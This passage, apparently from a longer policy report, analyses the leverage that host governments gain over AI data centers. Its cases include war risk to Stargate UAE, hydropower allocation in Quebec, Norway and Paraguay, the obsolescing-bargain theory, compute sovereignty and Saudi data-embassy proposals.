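| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
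| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE ranks sixth in the prolonged war. In the short war, the UAE site loses about 5% of its value. Delay seems to cause most of that loss, since a six-month delay alone lowers the value of a comparable American site by 3.5%. In the prolonged war, the UAE site loses about 11%, and a one-year delay would explain roughly half of that. Construction and insurance account for the rest, so they matter more as the war goes on.

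The assumed insurance rates may be too low. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war damage, so owners have to buy that cover separately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. That 5% rate is five times the one in their prolonged scenario. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, 100 MW of the site would cost about $3.8 billion. Insuring all of that at 5% a year would cost $190 million, about 17% of its annual revenue at Thomas's rate. Prices may have fallen since the first weeks of the war, and an owner might insure only part of the site, but the insurance could easily cost more than cheap Gulf energy saves.

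It is too early to say which scenario is closer. The war has lasted more than nine months, but the most intense fighting was at the beginning. Stargate UAE's first phase, which began before the war, was only a few months behind schedule in November, and slow chip licensing may have caused some of that delay. A project starting now has to import materials through ports disrupted by the fighting and recruit engineers to a country under threat. Just Security notes that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, so many of them could probably find work elsewhere.

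Investors have reacted differently. The British developer Pure DC paused decisions on expanding in Abu Dhabi and the wider region, while the investor Brookfield kept its $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar, according to Responsible Statecraft. Soliman (2026), in *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*, argues that the fundamentals of Gulf AI haven't changed. The Gulf still has energy and money, and Semafor cites a research firm's finding that the war had affected only a handful of the region's 233 data centers. But that count is weak evidence of the risk to a 5 GW campus, which would have been a far more valuable target than any of them.

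### Whether American data centers bring protection or attacks

Data centers might protect the Gulf states that host them, because the United States would have a strong reason to defend a country that held billions of dollars' worth of chips American companies relied on. Iran would know this and might hesitate to attack. Just Security describes speculation that Gulf states made their AI deals partly to secure American support after their oil income declines.

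The events of the war count against this theory. Iran attacked American data centers in the first days of the war, and AWS responded by telling customers to move their work elsewhere. By late June, Gulf allies had lost faith in the American security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). When American strikes resumed in July, the US military said it was targeting Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping and did not mention data centers.

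This was a weak test, though, because Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and could afford to lose a few buildings. A finished 5 GW campus would be much harder for the United States to replace. There were also no confirmed reports of a strike on Stargate UAE by early December. Fear of American retaliation may have deterred Iran, but Iran may equally have seen little point in destroying a site with no working chips, or preferred to keep it as something to threaten.

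The evidence that American compute attracts attacks is more direct, because Iran gave it as a reason. An Iranian news agency said that the Bahrain strike was meant to expose the role of such data centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. Nobody has shown that the damaged buildings did any of this work, but an attacker can't easily tell which data centers do.

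Still, Iran would probably have attacked the UAE and Bahrain even without the data centers, since both countries host American forces. The data centers gave Iran more targets and a way to disrupt civilian life. They also let it use a new kind of threat. In the April video, Iran threatened a campus in Abu Dhabi to try to influence a bombing decision in Washington. The UAE stood to lose the campus but had no authority over that decision.

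### Harder sites to inspect

Reuters doesn't mention inspection in its account of the redesign, so the redesign's effects on oversight must be inferred. Most clearly, outsiders would learn less from satellite images, which Just Security used to judge that work on Stargate UAE was continuing and which Epoch AI relies on for its estimates. An underground hall would hide much of the evidence, although it would still need power lines and a way to get rid of heat.

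Spreading data centers across more sites would also give foreign inspectors more places to visit and, if some were in other emirates, more local authorities to deal with. Putting military and commercial computers inside the same mountain would give officials a good reason to keep inspectors away from both.

Inspectors with a right to enter could still count chips in a tunnel, and G42's planned monitoring system would work the same way underground. But outsiders would depend more on the UAE's permission and on what G42 chose to share, just after the United States had given up the licenses it could have used to demand access.

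## Quebec, Norway and Paraguay: deciding who gets hydropower

In Quebec, Norway and Paraguay, cheap electricity comes mostly from existing dams, and a developer has to get it through a public utility or a regulated grid company. This can give a government more say at the start of a project than Texas has, because a developer in West Texas can buy gas and install its own turbines without asking a utility for power. Quebec has used this control the most. Data centers received only one of the first 22 large blocks of electricity it awarded under its current system. But none of the three governments has made cheap hydropower depend on how a developer trains or tests its AI models.

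### Why a fixed supply changes the bargain

A data center with its own gas plant adds to the supply of electricity, so the host's other customers have about as much power whether or not the data center is built. Hydropower is harder to expand, because a dam can only use the water that the river brings and a new one takes many years to build. When the surplus runs low, power that goes to a data center is no longer available to a factory or a foreign buyer.

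This strengthens a government with other customers waiting, because it loses little by refusing one. It also limits what the government can offer. According to Hydro-Québec's *Demande d’accès à l’information DAI-2026-0245* (2026), Quebec had 80 data centers in April 2026, and together they used about 200 MW at peak. The computing hardware at Abilene alone can draw four times as much.

### How Quebec allocates large blocks of power

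Hydro-Québec, which the province owns, generates, transmits and distributes electricity. Under a 2023 law, it needs permission from the minister of economy, innovation and energy to supply a new project of 5 MW or more.

A developer applies to Hydro-Québec or, in some places, a municipal utility. The first check is whether the grid has room, according to the government's description of the process in a file at the Régie de l'énergie (2024), the province's energy regulator. The government and Hydro-Québec then compare the projects with one another rather than taking them in order of arrival, as the law firm BLG's *Data centre regulation in Québec* (2026) explains. They look for the greatest benefit per megawatt, which can favor a small factory over a huge data center.

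The official criteria, which Gouvernement du Québec's *Attribution responsable et durable de notre électricité* (2023) lists, are:

- the project's effect on the grid
- its benefits for the economy and regional development
- its environmental and social impact
- its consistency with government policy

The minister can refuse a project, defer it, or approve it with conditions such as financial guarantees, better energy efficiency and construction deadlines. Reviewers also consider whether the developer will reuse waste heat, for example to warm nearby buildings.

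In the first round, 21 projects requested 2,671 MW, and the province granted 956 MW to 11 of them, according to Gouvernement du Québec's *Une première sélection de projets industriels de plus de 5 MW* (2023). One of the 11 was a data center. In 2024 the government chose another 11 projects, none of them data centers. Dunsky's *Balisage des tarifs pour centre de données* (2026), a consultant's report for Hydro-Québec, attributes the absence of data centers to their limited economic benefits, especially in jobs, compared with manufacturing.

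The government became more welcoming in October 2025, when it suggested that data centers could get new blocks of power. It wanted more computing under local control, but Dunsky also cites a Radio-Canada report that the deciding factor was developers' offer to pay more than other large customers. Hydro-Québec raised its forecast of data centers' peak demand in 2035 from 664 to 1,102 MW. The new forecast for the whole province is still less than Colossus 2 can draw today.

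Some of the rules are meant to stop developers from exploiting the allocation process. A cabinet memo from the Gouvernement du Québec (2025) proposed counting related companies' requests together, so that a developer couldn't split a 12 MW project into three requests of 4 MW. Hydro-Québec also charges large customers whose highest demand over 12 billing periods is below 60% of the power they reserved. A data center that reserved 100 MW and never used more than 40 MW would pay for the 20 MW shortfall. Several operators have challenged the charge in court. An unused reservation on a crowded grid can keep another customer out, but the charge would make little sense for a site that generates its own power.

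### Bitcoin miners and the price of Quebec's power

Quebec had already practiced this kind of rationing on Bitcoin miners. In 2018 it had set aside 158 MW for them, plus 210 MW on municipal networks, according to a letter from Hydro-Québec. The Régie then approved another 300 MW, and Hydro-Québec invited bids for it in 2019. Since then the province has turned against mining, and Hydro-Québec now wants miners to pay even more than data centers:

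| | Large data centers | Cryptocurrency miners |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's permission required from | 5 MW | 50 kW |
| Proposed average rate, in Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 13¢ | 19.5¢ |
| Transition period for existing customers | 5 years | 3 years |
| Use in early 2026 | About 190 MW | About 115 MW |
| Expected growth by 2035 | To roughly 1,000 MW for all data centers | None |

The 13¢ rate is about double what large customers now pay. Hydro-Québec says in *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) that it wants these businesses to cover the costs of their demand while paying prices similar to those elsewhere in North America. Dunsky found that 13¢ was about average for neighboring places and the main data center markets. Hydro-Québec paid for that comparison but had a reason to want it to be accurate, since too high a price would drive away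 customers it expects to profit from.

The minister decides who gets power, but the Régie sets the price. In early 2026 the government issued two decrees supporting the rate increases, and in October a judge struck them down. She ruled that the government could express its concerns to the Régie but couldn't impose an outcome, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). Hydro-Québec did not withdraw its request, and the Régie was still hearing objections on December 7.

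At that hearing, Gabriel Angeli, founder of the data center company First Block, said no Quebec cloud company could afford the new rate. *Hausse des tarifs d'Hydro-Québec* (Reynolds, 2026) also reports an alternative from Brady Yauch, a consultant for the industry's lawyers, who suggested limiting data centers' power use at peak times so that the utility wouldn't have to expand the grid for a few weeks of extreme weather. That could help in Quebec, where electric heating causes a winter peak, but it wouldn't give the province a larger share of the income from AI.

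Angeli may be right about small cloud companies, but a frontier AI developer could probably pay. A 100 MW site running all year would pay about C$57 million more at 13¢ than at half that price. That is US$41 million at an illustrative exchange rate of 72 US cents, or about two weeks of revenue at Thomas's rate. The price could therefore push out the local companies that Quebec wants for its digital independence while having little effect on the American giants.

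The same US$41 million is about six times the gas taxes and royalties in the earlier example of a 100 MW gas-powered site. Some of it would have to pay for new power plants, so it isn't all profit for Quebec. But a public owner of old, cheap dams can collect a resource rent directly by raising the price of electricity.

Some Quebec cities have different interests from the province's utility. Sherbrooke has its own electricity distributor, which buys and resells power. In one year, the city sold C$12.7 million of electricity to the company behind a proposed large data center there, according to *Le Sherbrooke playbook* (Beaulieu-Kratchanov, 2026). *Fast track* (Beaulieu-Kratchanov, 2026) describes how city hall tried to persuade the minister to let the project skip steps. A strict provincial process is useful here because the city would profit if the project were approved.

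Équiterre's *Notre électricité doit servir au Québec, pas aux milliardaires* calls for a moratorium on new data centers. It objects that foreign companies own most of the proposed projects and that Quebec has no clear rules for data centers. The second objection is too strong, given how few data centers got power in 2023 and 2024. But the existing rules are about electricity, and none of the four criteria mentions AI safety or a model's purpose, although "consistency with government policy" is broad enough that a future minister might try to include them.

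### Norway's duty to connect

Norway also gets most of its electricity from hydropower, but its government doesn't choose among large customers as Quebec's does. Regulated grid companies have a legal duty to connect new customers. If the grid is full, a customer may have to wait for an upgrade and help pay for it. Grid companies can favor projects that are closer to ready, but they generally can't reject one because of the business it's in.

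The drawback of Norway's approach became obvious in 2023, when the ammunition maker Nammo wanted to expand a factory during the war in Ukraine. Its chief executive complained that a data center for TikTok had taken the area's spare electricity. The grid company had already promised the capacity to someone else, whereas a minister in Quebec could have given the factory priority.

The government has other ways to refuse or shape a project. Municipalities control zoning, and large new power lines need national permits. The Norwegian Government's data center strategy required every data center above 500 kW to register by July 1, 2025. That threshold covers sites hundreds of times smaller than a frontier AI campus. The strategy also sets rules for security and emergency preparedness and calls for better use of waste heat. These rules should help Norway protect the buildings and know who runs them,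 but they don't require developers to test the models inside.

A separate AI law could do that. In 2025 Norway proposed a law to adopt the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on companies that offer AI systems in Europe. Those duties depend mainly on where a company offers its system, so they would still apply to a developer that moved its chips out of Norway or never had any there.

Norway's government has been more willing to judge how electricity is used when the use is cryptocurrency mining. In June 2025 it announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers that mine with the most power-intensive technology. Karianne Tung, the digitalization minister, said mining "generates little in the way of jobs and income for the local community" (Rasmussen, 2025, *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining*). That reasoning could also apply to AI data centers,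 which employ few people for the power they use, but Norway has treated AI as part of its digital and green transition.

### The Narvik campus changes tenants

The biggest test of that choice is near Narvik, 220 km inside the Arctic Circle. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway there with Nscale, the British company that later bought the Monarch project in West Virginia, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes plans for 230 MW at first and another 290 MW later, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker each expected to own half of the site, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers.

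Tung laid the foundation stone that November. By then Microsoft had also signed up, according to Eidum's *UiT and Aker Nscale collaborate on major AI initiative* (2025). But OpenAI never completed its deal. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity first intended for OpenAI, adding 30,000 chips to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. Microsoft will start renting those chips in 2027. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* describes Nscale as the site's owner and doesn't mention Aker's half share.

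Norway welcomed a project that carried OpenAI's name, but Microsoft became the main tenant through a business decision by private companies. A host that wants a say over who uses a data center would have to include that right in a permit or contract before construction, and Norway's registration duty doesn't provide it.

People in Norway disagree about whether foreign computing is a good use of northern power. Supporters point out that the region has more electricity than it can use. Water Power Magazine reports that Kvandal, the chosen site, has plenty of hydropower, few local customers and limited power lines to export the surplus, which keeps prices low. Gas at Waha is in a similar situation. The project also came with an agreement that UiT, the region's university, calls its largest with a private company.

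Critics would rather keep the power for Norwegian industry and households, which benefit from the low prices the surplus creates. Running at its full 230 MW, the data center would use about 2 million MWh a year, more than 1% of what Norway generates. Demand that large is likely to raise northern prices somewhat, and the planned expansion would more than double it. The critics have a good point about who benefits, since most of the income from AI will go to companies abroad. But their case depends on another buyer being ready to use the power, because Norway gains little by leaving it unsold.

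### Paraguay's half of Itaipú

Paraguay and Brazil share the 14,000 MW Itaipú dam on the Paraná River. A 1973 treaty entitles each country to half of the dam's electricity. Paraguay has never needed its full half, and the treaty requires it to offer the rest to Brazil, so it can't simply sell that power to the highest bidder.

Biodiversidad LA, in a critical report on Paraguay's plans, puts the export price at about $50 per MWh, including compensation for giving up the energy. Many Paraguayans have long demanded a market price instead. The digital rights group TEDIC (2022) says the arrangement strips the country of its sovereignty over hydropower.

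The low export price helps explain why Paraguay has been keen to attract large electricity customers. Selling to a company at home is worthwhile if it pays more than $50 per MWh plus the cost of delivery. At a lower price, Paraguay would be subsidizing the company with money it could have earned from Brazil. For a 1,000 MW customer running all year, every $10 per MWh below the break-even price would cost Paraguay about $88 million a year.

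Bitcoin miners were the first to take up the offer in large numbers. They came to use more than 700 MW, about as much as one of Itaipú's 20 turbines can produce, and planned to reach 1,000 MW by the end of 2025, according to Alper's *Bitcoin Mining Not Causing Any Energy Issues, Says Paraguay Power Provider*. The head of ANDE, the state electricity company, said mining didn't affect the public's supply. ANDE sells the miners their power, so he has an interest in saying this, but Paraguay did have a surplus, unlike Kazakhstan when miners caused shortages there.

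In 2022 ANDE also introduced its first special tariff for miners, which was 6 to 58% above the standard rates, depending on voltage and time of use, according to CriptoNoticias. Nearly two years later it raised prices again by up to 16% for both miners and data centers, CriptoNoticias reported. By then the miners, like the owners of Ghana's smelter, had already installed their equipment.

Some miners avoided the tariffs by connecting to the grid illegally. ANDE raided these farms and seized their machines, and in 2024 Paraguay raised the maximum prison sentence for stealing electricity to ten years. A large AI campus is much less likely to steal power, since it needs its own substation and its demand is too large to pass for a neighborhood's. ANDE wants customers above 100 MW to build near its main substations, according to The Asunción Times' *Paraguay's Energy*.

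### A discount for AI

Paraguay took the opposite approach from Quebec in January 2026, when Decree 5306 created a special electricity tariff for "convergent industries," which include AI, high-performance computing and cloud services. The Asunción Times' *Paraguay Launches Preferential AI Electricity Rates* reports that companies must meet certified quality standards and that cryptocurrency miners can't get the discount. These conditions are meant to attract large technology companies, and neither regulates how they develop AI. ANDE, the state utility, could refuse to sign a power contract with a developer it distrusted, but the decree strongly encourages it to sign.

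The policy faces opposition within Paraguay, where MercoPress (2026) describes objections from energy experts and a labor dispute at ANDE. The government has found possible customers, though neither of the deals announced so far guarantees a working site. A company called X8 Cloud signed a memorandum with ANDE for what would be the country's largest AI data center, and President Santiago Peña announced an agreement with Taiwan for an AI investment that would use 1,000 MW, which Biodiversidad LA equates to the output of about one and a half Itaipú turbines.

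Paraguay may have less surplus to sell than these plans suggest. Electricity demand in March 2026 was 27% higher than a year earlier, according to The Asunción Times' *Paraguays Electricity Consumption Rises By 17.5% In First Quarter Of 2026*. The country used 3.3 million MWh that month, of which Itaipú supplied 2.7 million. Paraguay's half of the dam could produce at most 5.2 million MWh in a 31-day month, and the river seldom has enough water for that. A 1,000 MW data center running constantly would add 744,000 MWh, or 23% of the country's demand that month. If demand keeps growing quickly, a long-term discount could force Paraguay to build expensive new power plants for its own households while AI companies keep the cheap power.

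A shorter contract would reduce this risk, as would the kind of flexible terms that Ghana needed for its smelter.

### How much more say than in gas country

Quebec's minister can make a grant of electricity conditional on changes to the project, leverage that New Mexico's land commissioner lacked. Paraguay could bargain the same way through ANDE's contracts, but it has used its cheap power mainly to attract companies. Norway's government has less leverage because of the duty to connect, and its position is closer to that of a gas state with stricter permits.

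That leverage lasts only while the developer wants to be in Quebec. BLG warns that operators may take their projects to places with more flexible rules, such as Alberta and some US states that rely more on fossil fuels. A company that needs a gigawatt in two years would probably not wait for Quebec to allocate a few hundred megawatts. Quebec can therefore deny a data center its electricity much more easily than it can stop the developer from training the same model in Texas.

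A hydropower host can still change the price after a site is running. Dunsky found that 40% of the new North American rates it reviewed for data centers and other large customers also apply to existing data centers. An operator in Quebec has no other grid to buy from, whereas a developer with its own gas plant can look for another gas supplier. But the operator could leave when its chips wear out, so a utility that raised prices too far might lose its customer within a few years.

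All three governments already single out cryptocurrency mining for higher prices or tighter limits, which is a useful precedent for attaching AI rules to electricity. Quebec could, for example, try to make a power allocation conditional on the operator reporting large training runs. But an electricity meter can't distinguish training from inference, so Quebec would also need access to the operator's records to enforce the condition.

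## How much power hosting gives a government over AI

Hosting a data center can bring a government investment, tax revenue and closer ties with the United States. But none of the host governments in these cases has used a data center to change how a developer trains or tests its models. A government can put more pressure on a company that has already spent billions on a site than on one still choosing where to build. The chips wear out within a few years, however, and the host then needs the company, its suppliers and often the US government to agree to replace them.

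### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of how foreign companies and host governments bargain comes from the economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that, under this theory, a government has to offer good terms to a company that hasn't invested yet, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand higher taxes or take over the mine. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date as power shifts to the host.

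The theory fits the early 1970s, when many developing countries nationalized foreign mines and oil fields, but it fits manufacturing much less well. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin measured companies' bargaining success by the share of ownership they kept. He found that manufacturers' bargains mostly held, particularly in high-technology industries. A government that wants a company's next product has a reason to treat the company well. Another study found that in Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign companies first wanted to enter the market.

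Even resource companies could sometimes protect themselves. Chile nationalized two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy program by getting help from the US government, moving their rigs abroad and canceling investments.

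Nobody can move a data center's buildings or grid connection, just as nobody can move a mine. But its chips, like the equipment in a high-technology factory, need regular replacement, and nearly every host has to import them.

### Before construction

A developer that hasn't chosen a site can make governments compete for its project. Eden and colleagues note that by 2004 most governments had moved from "red tape" to "red carpet" treatment of foreign companies. West Virginia did much the same for data centers when it overrode its counties' zoning rules.

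A government that can provide power quickly has more bargaining power. If a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $543 million, a host that can save the developer a year could ask for several hundred million dollars in taxes or other commitments and still be the best choice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend bargains like this, with faster approval for developers that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades. Few hosts have asked for nearly that much. Doña Ana County negotiated $360 million from Project Jupiter, but that is spread over 30 years, and the project is many times larger than the 100 MW site.

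### After construction, and when the chips wear out

According to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI data center. Companies replace this equipment every three to six years, so the value of the investment that a host government can use as leverage changes a lot over time.

Suppose a 100 MW site costs $4 billion, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the same amount of capacity at Stargate UAE. The computing equipment lasts five years, the buildings and power plant last twenty, and both lose value at a steady rate:

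| Time since opening | Computing equipment | Buildings and power plant | Total the owner could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 2 years | $1.9 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 4 years | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5 years, before new chips | $0 | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 5 years, after new chips | $3.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.8 billion |

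Vernon's theory fits a data center's first couple of years well. The host can raise taxes or electricity prices, much as Ghana did with its smelter and Paraguay with its Bitcoin miners, and the owner will probably pay. By the fifth year the owner has much less to lose. It can withhold new chips until the government promises better terms, or install them in another country.

The host still has something to offer at that point. An owner that leaves gives up buildings worth $0.6 billion and a working power connection, which could take years to get elsewhere. But the owner knows roughly when its chips will wear out, so it can prepare another site in advance.

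A host government that seized a data center wouldn't benefit for long. The oil wells that governments nationalized in the 1970s could produce for decades, but a data center's machines would age, and the government might struggle to find spare parts or customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a model running in a local data center falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it.

If a company from the host country owns the chips, its need to replace them gives power to the foreign supplier and that supplier's government. Under the July 2026 rule, for example, G42 can buy American chips without a license only until April 2027, unless the United States extends this. Its newest chips will not need replacing until long after that. China is not yet much of an alternative supplier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production of AI chips in 2026 will be only 1 to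 2% of American production.

Texas and West Virginia don't have this problem, because developers there don't need an export license. When chips in those states wear out, only the developer regains bargaining power.

### Who runs data centers outside the United States

A foreign operator gives its home government a legal claim over a data center. To estimate how common this is, Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries. They asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects," used other searches where it found nothing clear, and checked the original sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total:

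| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment. The American share could be much higher, since more than a third of the investment is in projects with no known operator. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the investment.

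The study also reports that foreign companies operate 53% of the investment, but that figure seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49%.

Richardson and colleagues then estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with the 54% that a market research firm places in the United States and add 48% of the rest. For AI data centers, their estimate is as high as 80%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put about 75% of advanced AI computing in the United States and 14% in China. If American companies ran 56% of the remaining 11%, the total would be almost the same, at 81%. Most of it would be within US jurisdiction simply because it is in the United States.

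These numbers are rough because they are based on investment rather than computing power, some of the projects may never open, and public information about China is poor. Searching for "sovereign" projects may also have found a disproportionate number of data centers that governments publicize, compared with ordinary commercial ones. The data end before Stargate UAE and most of the other large foreign projects described here.

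The study also has some evidence that host governments have power. About 12% of the projects had serious setbacks, and politics or regulation in the host country was among the most common causes. In the Netherlands, where a quarter of projects had setbacks, environmental rules were consistently the cause. Host governments can delay a data center, but that doesn't give them any say over what runs inside once it opens.

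### Territory, owner and chip maker

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), separate three kinds of control that people often treat as one. They ask how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country the data center's owner comes from, and which country the chip company comes from. The answers can be very different for the same building:

| Site | Territory | Owner or operator | Chip designer |
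|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | United States | Oracle (US) | Nvidia (US) |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 (UAE) is the likely chip owner; OpenAI and Oracle (US) will operate it | Nvidia (US) |
| Narvik | Norway | Nscale (UK) | Nvidia (US) |

Narvik resembles the invented Veldia example, with Norway as the host, Britain as the operator's home and the United States as the source of the chips. Authority is divided even in Abilene, where the United States fills all three roles. The federal government has most of the authority over the companies, while Texas's authority is mainly over the land and electricity.

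Hawkins and colleagues studied nine large cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 of the companies' 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centers run by their own companies. Even fewer also designed the chips in them, since most of the chips came from Nvidia.

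An earlier census by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, sorted countries by the kind of AI work their data centers could do. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in 187 cloud regions. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries had chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries had no AI chips in the public cloud. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips.

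These categories can change quickly. In 2023 the UAE had three cloud regions and none of the chips the census covered, which made it a Compute Desert by this measure. Three years later it was about to open the first part of one of the world's largest planned AI campuses. The census counted regions instead of chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counted as much as one with tens of thousands. It left out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters, so it would miss a site like Colossus 2.

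Moving from South to North gives a country better computers on its territory, but the owner and the chip supplier may be as foreign as before. Having the chips nearby somewhat helps a government worried about losing access in a crisis. It helps less if the government is worried about foreign courts, since an American operator still has to obey American orders for data.

### Whether a host could withhold compute like oil

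Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain power like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a share under 10 percent would probably be enough to do real damage if the host could "credibly" take it offline. Lehdonvirta has also compared countries that host AI computing to oil producers.

Some facts support comparing host governments to oil exporters. Oil importers keep emergency reserves, but nobody can store computing power. Most AI companies have few idle chips, so a sudden loss of computing power would force them to cut back some of their work. A developer that relied heavily on one country could be badly hurt even if the worldwide effect were small.

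But even a single-digit share is a lot of hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centers will use more than 100 GW by 2030. The whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would account for less than 5% of that, and its first phase is only 200 MW.

The world could also make up the loss fairly quickly while the industry is growing. If total capacity were growing by, say, 50% a year, losing 5% of it would set the world back by six or seven weeks. An oil embargo can last much longer without new supply replacing the lost oil.

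Developers could reduce their losses by moving work to other data centers. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as hard to move, everyday use of models as moderately hard, and batch jobs that can wait as easy. These are qualitative judgments, and training may be easier to move than this if a developer has another large cluster. The developer could restart training there from a saved copy and postpone less important work. The host would then be taking away only the least valuable 5% of the developer's computing.

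The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers were a partial test of how much power hosting gives a government over AI. The customers known to have suffered were mostly local businesses, which suggests that a host that shuts down ordinary cloud services may hurt its own economy first. Those data centers weren't frontier AI sites, so the attacks provide little evidence about how losing a gigawatt of data center capacity would affect OpenAI.

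How much a shutdown costs the host depends on who owns the site. Unlike oil left in the ground, unused computing time can't be sold later, and the chips keep aging. At Thomas's rate, a gigawatt earns about $30 million a day. If G42 owns the chips, a company backed by the Emirati state would bear much of that loss. A host with a foreign-owned site would lose less by carrying out its threat, only some taxes and electricity sales, but it would be depriving foreign owners of the use of their property and could expect their governments to respond.

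The strongest objection to the OPEC comparison is that oil exporters didn't need their customers' permission to keep pumping, while a host that cut off American companies could lose its supply of American chips. If that happened, it would have little left to withhold within three to six years. A bloc of hosts would have the same weakness unless it included countries whose power comes from supplying the industry rather than from hosting data centers. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and China does nearly 90% of the world's rare-earth processing, according to *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026).

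So a host could probably do serious damage once, especially to a developer with few other sites. That ability may make other governments careful around it, but it doesn't let the host set terms for the industry year after year, as OPEC members could when they controlled a product the world kept needing.

### Data embassies

Some hosts are considering giving up authority over data centers by allowing data embassies. A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg.

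Saudi Arabia wants to do this on a much larger scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published a draft Global AI Hub Law. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), the draft would create three types of hub:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government, which would operate it alone (DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025)).
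- An extended hub would have an outside operator under shared oversight.
- A virtual hub would belong to a service provider that CST had approved, and the law of the customer's home country would apply to the customer's systems (TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*).

An American company could, for example, run its models in Riyadh under American law, with Saudi Arabia supplying the land and electricity. This addresses Vernon's problem, because a company worried that the host will change the rules after construction may invest more readily if the host has promised that its rules won't apply. The company would still depend on Saudi Arabia's willingness to keep that promise, since Saudi police could enter the building and Saudi power companies could cut off its electricity.

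Saudi Arabia also wanted chips. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help the kingdom get American chips that export controls had kept out. But the law doesn't seem to have been necessary for that, since the United States approved chips for the Saudi state company Humain in November 2025, while the law was still a draft.

Saudi Arabia's hub law was apparently still a draft in mid-2026. In June, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as under review after the public consultation. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) listed new Saudi AI policies, including a national framework for AI risks and a data policy, but not the hub law.

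If Saudi Arabia adopts the law, it may gain investment and better relations with the governments that use the hubs. In return, it would give up much of its legal authority over what happens inside the hubs, and a host needs that authority to regulate AI through its data centers.

### Where governments have used their leverage

Governments and researchers often describe hosting as a source of power, but there are fewer cases in which somebody used that power and got something for it:

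| Government | What it could give or withhold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips for G42 | G42 gave up Chinese hardware, and the UAE promised investment |
| Doña Ana County | A property tax exemption | Developers agreed to pay $360 million |
| Quebec | Large blocks of hydropower | Data centers got one of the first 22 |
| New Mexico's land commissioner | A pipeline route over state land | The project had to look for another route, and the state won no concessions |
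| UAE | Land, power and investment for American AI companies | It got easier access to chips, but its military support may explain this better |
| Gulf monarchies | A home for American data centers | No clear evidence of extra American protection |

The first four governments used leverage, though New Mexico's commissioner gained little from it. The last two rows mostly list claims, because nobody can tell how much the campus contributed to the UAE's easier access to chips.

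The successful uses of this power concerned money, electricity, suppliers and investment. No government in these cases required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit a training run or refuse a customer because of how it planned to use a model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide AI infrastructure to have "a substantial say" over safety evaluations and permitted uses. That may happen, but none of these cases is an example of it.

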